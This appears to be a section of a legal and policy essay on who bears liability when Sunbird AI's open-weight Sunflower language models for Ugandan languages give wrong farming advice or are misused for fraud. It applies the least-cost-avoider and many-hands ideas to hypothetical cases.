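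On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, the larger Sunflower model scored 41.7%, compared with 64.8% for GPT-4o. Volunteers looked for safety problems and bias, and the team added training data to fix what they found, but the report contains no safety scores. Akera and colleagues report that the model still made up facts, tried to answer questions about things that did not exist, and sometimes replied in the wrong language. It also made mistakes when users asked it to translate a single word, which is worrying if the word names a chemical.

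Sunbird published both models under Apache 2.0. Its documentation for the smaller one, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B*, warns against using the model as the sole decision maker in medical, legal, financial or safety-critical work, but does not list farming. At the launch, Sunbird's director, Ernest Mwebaze, promised Ugandans "agricultural advice for better crop yields", according to PC Tech Magazine's *Sunbird AI Launches a Multilingual AI Model to Bridge Language Gaps*. Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance similarly described "a farmer in Masaka getting agricultural advice in Luganda" in *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*. A programmer who read the documentation and a farmer who heard the speeches would have had different ideas of what Sunflower was for.

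It is less clear how farmers use Sunflower. Reports by RFI (on allAfrica) and Xinhua both describe it as giving farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 languages, but neither gives a number of users. *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*, on Sunbird AI's website, describes a voice service for farmers in northern Uganda that Sunbird built with Amara Hub, another non-profit. That service uses Sunbird's speech and translation tools, but Sunbird does not claim that Sunflower writes the advice.

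Sunbird's newer work includes a version built on Google's Gemma 4, which covers text and speech in 69 African languages. In 2026 it also released *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, which is built on an Alibaba model. On the same translation test, the Qwen version scored 0.56 in Luganda and the smaller Gemma version scored 0.47. Both are previews whose weights will change, and Sunbird asks people not to build finished products on them. The Gemma version's speech results are a good reason to follow that advice. According to its model card, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, it got about half the words wrong when it transcribed Luganda, although many of those errors were probably small, since it got only 17% of the characters wrong.

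### The least-cost avoider and the problem of many hands

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the loss fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to take the precaution. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

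Suppose an advice service has 1,000 farmers, and wrong pesticide advice costs two of them a $300 crop every season. If an agronomist could find the error in a day for $60, the service should pay the $60 to prevent a $600 loss. Alibaba could prevent the same loss only by hiring people who know Luganda and Ugandan crops, which would cost far more than $600. These numbers are illustrative, and a court would rarely have reliable figures.

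The least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, might be a poor farmer who could have read a label, even if others are richer or more to blame. Calabresi treated justice as a limit on what the law may do to reduce costs.

The problem of many hands, an idea from political philosophy, is that when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson described it in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She also named other barriers to accountability, including the habit of blaming the computer and companies' practice of owning software while refusing liability for it. An open-weight developer refuses liability too, but unlike those companies it gives up most of its control over the software.

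Alibaba trained the base model for Sunflower, Sunbird retrained it, a volunteer may have compressed the result, and somebody else wrote the instructions for the assistant that farmers use. Each of them could have acted sensibly and still contributed to a wrong answer.

### A lost tomato crop

Suppose a farmers' cooperative in Masaka downloads the smaller Sunflower and offers it to members as a free advice line. A member asks in Luganda what to spray on tomatoes with caterpillars. The assistant names a weedkiller, he sprays it, and the plants die.

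| Party | Could it foresee this? | Its cheapest precaution | What it gained | Can a Ugandan court reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Only that its models sometimes make things up | Better general accuracy; crop tests in Luganda would cost it a lot | Reputation, perhaps cloud customers | With difficulty |
| Hugging Face | No | Showing Sunbird's warnings beside the file | Traffic | With difficulty |
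| Sunbird | Yes, from its own tests | Testing common pesticide questions once; a warning that names farming | Grants, reputation, progress in its mission | Yes |
| Cooperative | Yes, it knew what members would ask | Answering pesticide questions from a fixed list | A service without paying for more advisers | Yes |
| Farmer | Perhaps, if he could read the label | Checking the label or asking the shop | Free advice | He would be the claimant |
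| Ugandan state | In general terms | Publishing approved products and doses in local languages | Credit for the launch | Yes |

The cooperative could hardly claim that bad advice was unforeseeable. General models often do badly on smallholders' questions because most farming text on the internet is about large farms, according to Stewart Collis, who works on digital farming at the Gates Foundation (quoted in Qian Xiaoyan, 2026, *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？*, a Chinese business news report from Yicai). An English manual for a 500-hectare farm may recommend products that nobody sells in Masaka.

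The cooperative could also have set up the service to recognise questions about sprays and answer them from a list that an agronomist had checked. This was the easiest precaution because it did not require improving the model. Uganda's agriculture ministry already registers pesticides, so much of the material for such a list exists.

Having an expert read every answer before it goes out would be safer, but experts might not be able to keep up. University of Cambridge's *AI for Science Summit 2024* (2024) describes an earlier project in which so many farmers sent questions to agricultural experts that the experts were overwhelmed. The researchers then used the stored questions and answers to build an AI model. The same collection would make a good test for farming assistants because it contains farmers' real questions.

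Sunbird comes a close second. If it tested 200 common pesticide questions in Luganda, every service using the model would benefit, and cooperatives would not each have to repeat the work. But Sunbird cannot see how a cooperative has set up its assistant or whether it is running a compressed copy of the model. It would be sensible to expect Sunbird to publish the faults it knows about and the cooperative to check the advice its assistant gives.

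Ugandan courts do not appear to have ruled on advice from an AI system, so any claim would rest on general principles. Uganda inherited the English law of negligence. The farmer would have to prove that the cooperative owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that this caused his loss. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), Britain's highest court held that someone who gives advice can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. Ugandan judges often follow English judgments, though they do not have to. A cooperative that invites members to ask what to spray fits this principle fairly well.

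The claim against Sunbird is weaker, because Sunbird had no dealings with the farmer and had told developers that the model could produce made-up information. But its director had promoted the model for farming advice, and the warnings were in English documentation that few farmers would see. The licence's disclaimer would not bind the farmer, as explained earlier. A judge could decide either way on whether the launch speeches created a duty.

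Other laws would help him less:

- **Contract.** If members paid for the service, the Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act of 2017 would require the cooperative to use reasonable care and skill. A free service may involve no contract.
- **Consumer law.** As of 2025 Uganda had no general consumer protection act like South Africa's.
- **Data protection.** The 2019 Act compensates people for misuse of their personal data, which doesn't cover dead tomatoes. It does let the farmer ask the cooperative for the data it holds about him, which could include the conversation.

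He could also sue the state, through the Attorney General. The ministry's enthusiasm at the launch was probably too general to count as advice to one farmer about one crop. He would have a better case if a government extension officer had told him to follow the assistant's instructions.

### Fraud in Lugbara

Suppose a stranger downloads the smaller Sunflower, removes its refusals and uses it to write text messages in Lugbara, a language of north-western Uganda. In the messages, the stranger poses as the Parish Development Model, a government programme for subsistence households, and asks for a small registration fee by mobile money, which hundreds of people pay.

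Removing the refusals probably made little difference, because a message asking for a fee looks ordinary and a model built for translation would most likely have translated it anyway. Sunflower's main contribution to the fraud was its ability to translate into Lugbara. The smaller Sunflower model scored 0.407 when translating from English into Lugbara, while Gemini, the best of the closed models tested, scored 0.188. Gemini did slightly better than Sunflower in Luganda, so a fraudster using that language could have relied on an ordinary chatbot. The victims' argument that Sunflower made the fraud possible is therefore much stronger for Lugbara than for Luganda.

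Alibaba could foresee that people would remove Qwen's refusals, since they do it constantly. But the translation ability that mattered came from Sunbird. Across the 31 languages, Qwen 3 averaged 0.192 on the translation test, and Sunflower, which Sunbird built on it, averaged 0.400. Alibaba gained nothing from the fraud and had no easy way to stop it.

Hugging Face could do nothing about an altered copy that the fraudster kept to himself.

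Sunbird could foresee fraud only in the general way that anyone who publishes a good translator can. It can still take the easy precaution of controlling who downloads the model. For the larger Sunflower, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B* requires people to log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions first. Sunbird also asks people to share their contact details before downloading a speech model, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Speech*. These steps take honest users a minute, but a fraudster can give a false name or look for a copy elsewhere. Hugging Face already has seven compressed versions of the larger model.

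The cooperative in Masaka is connected to this fraud only if the list of phone numbers came from its records. If it had left members' numbers unprotected, the members could claim compensation under the 2019 Act for the resulting damage or distress, and the cooperative could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Because the claim would be about the stolen list, its outcome would be the same if the fraudster had written every message by hand.

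The end user in this case is the criminal. His victims never used Sunflower, and they could have protected themselves by ringing the parish office if they had known to be suspicious. The state could warn people, in Lugbara, that the programme never asks for fees by text message. It already works with Sunbird on translation for the programme, so this should be cheap.

The least-cost avoider may be outside Sunflower's supply chain. A mobile money company can notice that a new account is collecting hundreds of identical small payments and freeze it. This works whichever model the fraudster used, if any.

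If the police found the fraudster, a Ugandan court could convict him of electronic fraud under the Computer Misuse Act of 2011, and his victims could sue him. A claim against Sunbird would probably fail. The common law seldom holds anyone liable for a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing unless they had some control over the wrongdoer or had created a special danger. Sunbird had no control over the fraudster. Whether publishing a model's weights can create a special danger is untested in Uganda, and a translation model would be a weak test case. The argument would be stronger against somebody who knowingly published a model adapted for writing malware.

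The cooperative should answer for the harmful tomato advice because it ran the service that gave it and could have changed that service at any time before the farmer asked his question. In the Lugbara fraud, nobody in the chain had that kind of control after the download. If a law put every duty on the deployer, the fraud victims could claim only against the criminal, which is roughly their position today. Making publishers pay for all misuse would hold Sunbird liable for a crime it could not have stopped and give the cooperative no reason to check its spray advice.

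### Records that would settle it

Like the mother in Nairobi, the farmer would need a record of the conversation and of the model's version. If he used a voice service, the cooperative should keep the recording as well as the transcript, because the software may have written down "weeds" when he said "caterpillars". That is quite possible given the Gemma version's error rate in Luganda. The model would then have given a reasonable answer to the wrong question, and the fault would lie in the speech recognition.

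The comparison described earlier would involve Qwen 3 (the base model), Sunbird's Sunflower and the copy on the cooperative's server. If only the cooperative's copy recommends weedkiller, somebody introduced the fault after Sunbird published the model. Comparing Sunflower with Qwen is harder because Qwen understands Luganda so poorly that a bad answer from it might mean nothing, so the expert should also ask Qwen in English.

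The China Media Project made a rough comparison between Sunflower, Sunbird's adapted model, and Alibaba's own Qwen models on a political question. Asked why Ugandan members of parliament earn so much, Sunflower answered that they work hard and that high pay attracts talent, while the Qwen models readily mentioned the public controversy. That suggests the difference came from Sunbird's training or data, not from Alibaba. However, the researchers questioned Sunflower in Luganda and do not specify which language they used with Qwen, so the language could also explain the difference.

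The cooperative has to keep its own copy of the model file, especially if it uses one of Sunbird's previews, because Sunbird plans to change those weights. In *Sunbird Tutor · Gemma 4 E2B*, Sunbird AI describes its school assistant, which runs entirely offline on Android phones. If a farming assistant ran the same way, no server would hold a record, so the app itself would have to save the conversation.

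None of this would prove that the weedkiller killed the tomatoes. The farmer would also need the container, the receipt, photographs of the field and someone qualified to rule out blight. He is more likely to lose his case because he lacks these than because he lacks computer logs.

Victims of the fraud would need different evidence. The messages would not show which model wrote them. Payment and phone records might lead the police to a suspect, whose computer would then show whether he had used Sunflower. A list of the accounts that had downloaded the model, with dates, might help confirm this. Sunbird would have to protect that list as personal data under the data protection law.

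A contact list is more useful for dealing with faults in a model than with criminal use of it. The two previews had about 400 downloads each in a recent month. If Sunbird discovered that a model was confusing weedkillers with insecticides, it could write to everyone who had left an address. Alibaba could not do the same, because its models have hundreds of millions of downloads.

### A two-person start-up

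Sunbird had two international funders, professional translators for 31 languages and volunteers who tested the models in person. Suppose two graduates in Mbarara download Sunflower, train an adapter on leaflets about bananas and sell the result to a few cooperatives. A rule written with Sunbird in mind might require published scores in every language, a team of testers and a permanent contact for complaints, which the two graduates could not provide.

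The common law makes little allowance for inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, because the people she might injure needed the same protection. Similarly, a farmer in Mbarara who loses his bananas after following bad advice suffers the same loss whether the company that advised him was large or small.

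A fair rule could tie the amount of testing to what the company offers. The graduates' assistant covers one crop in one language, so an agronomist could read its answers to 50 common questions, at two minutes each, in less than two hours. The graduates could skip this check for sprays by having the assistant decline to name any product. Sunbird invites people to use its model for almost anything in 31 languages, so it would have much more to check, and it has the staff and partners to do it. Only those who publish weights would have to control downloads and warn users, so these duties would apply to the graduates only if they uploaded their own version.

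Even so, if wrong advice ruined 50 farms and a court ordered the two graduates to pay, they would go bankrupt before compensating most of the farmers. Insurance would be the usual solution, but it is unclear whether any Ugandan insurer would cover advice from an AI system, or at what price. The cooperatives could share the risk by contract, since they chose the product and could spread a loss across more people.

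A rule that is too strict would also do harm. Collis estimates that AI advice could add $160 to $170 per season to a farming household's income in Africa. He promotes such tools, so this may be optimistic, but farmers who lose a useful service are worse off too, and no court will hear from them. A strict rule could also discourage Sunbird, whose Hugging Face page makes users responsible for complying with local laws. If courts ignored that and made Sunbird pay whenever a small company failed, it would have good reason to stop publishing its models. The next two graduates would then have to start from Qwen itself, which understands Ugandan languages much less well.
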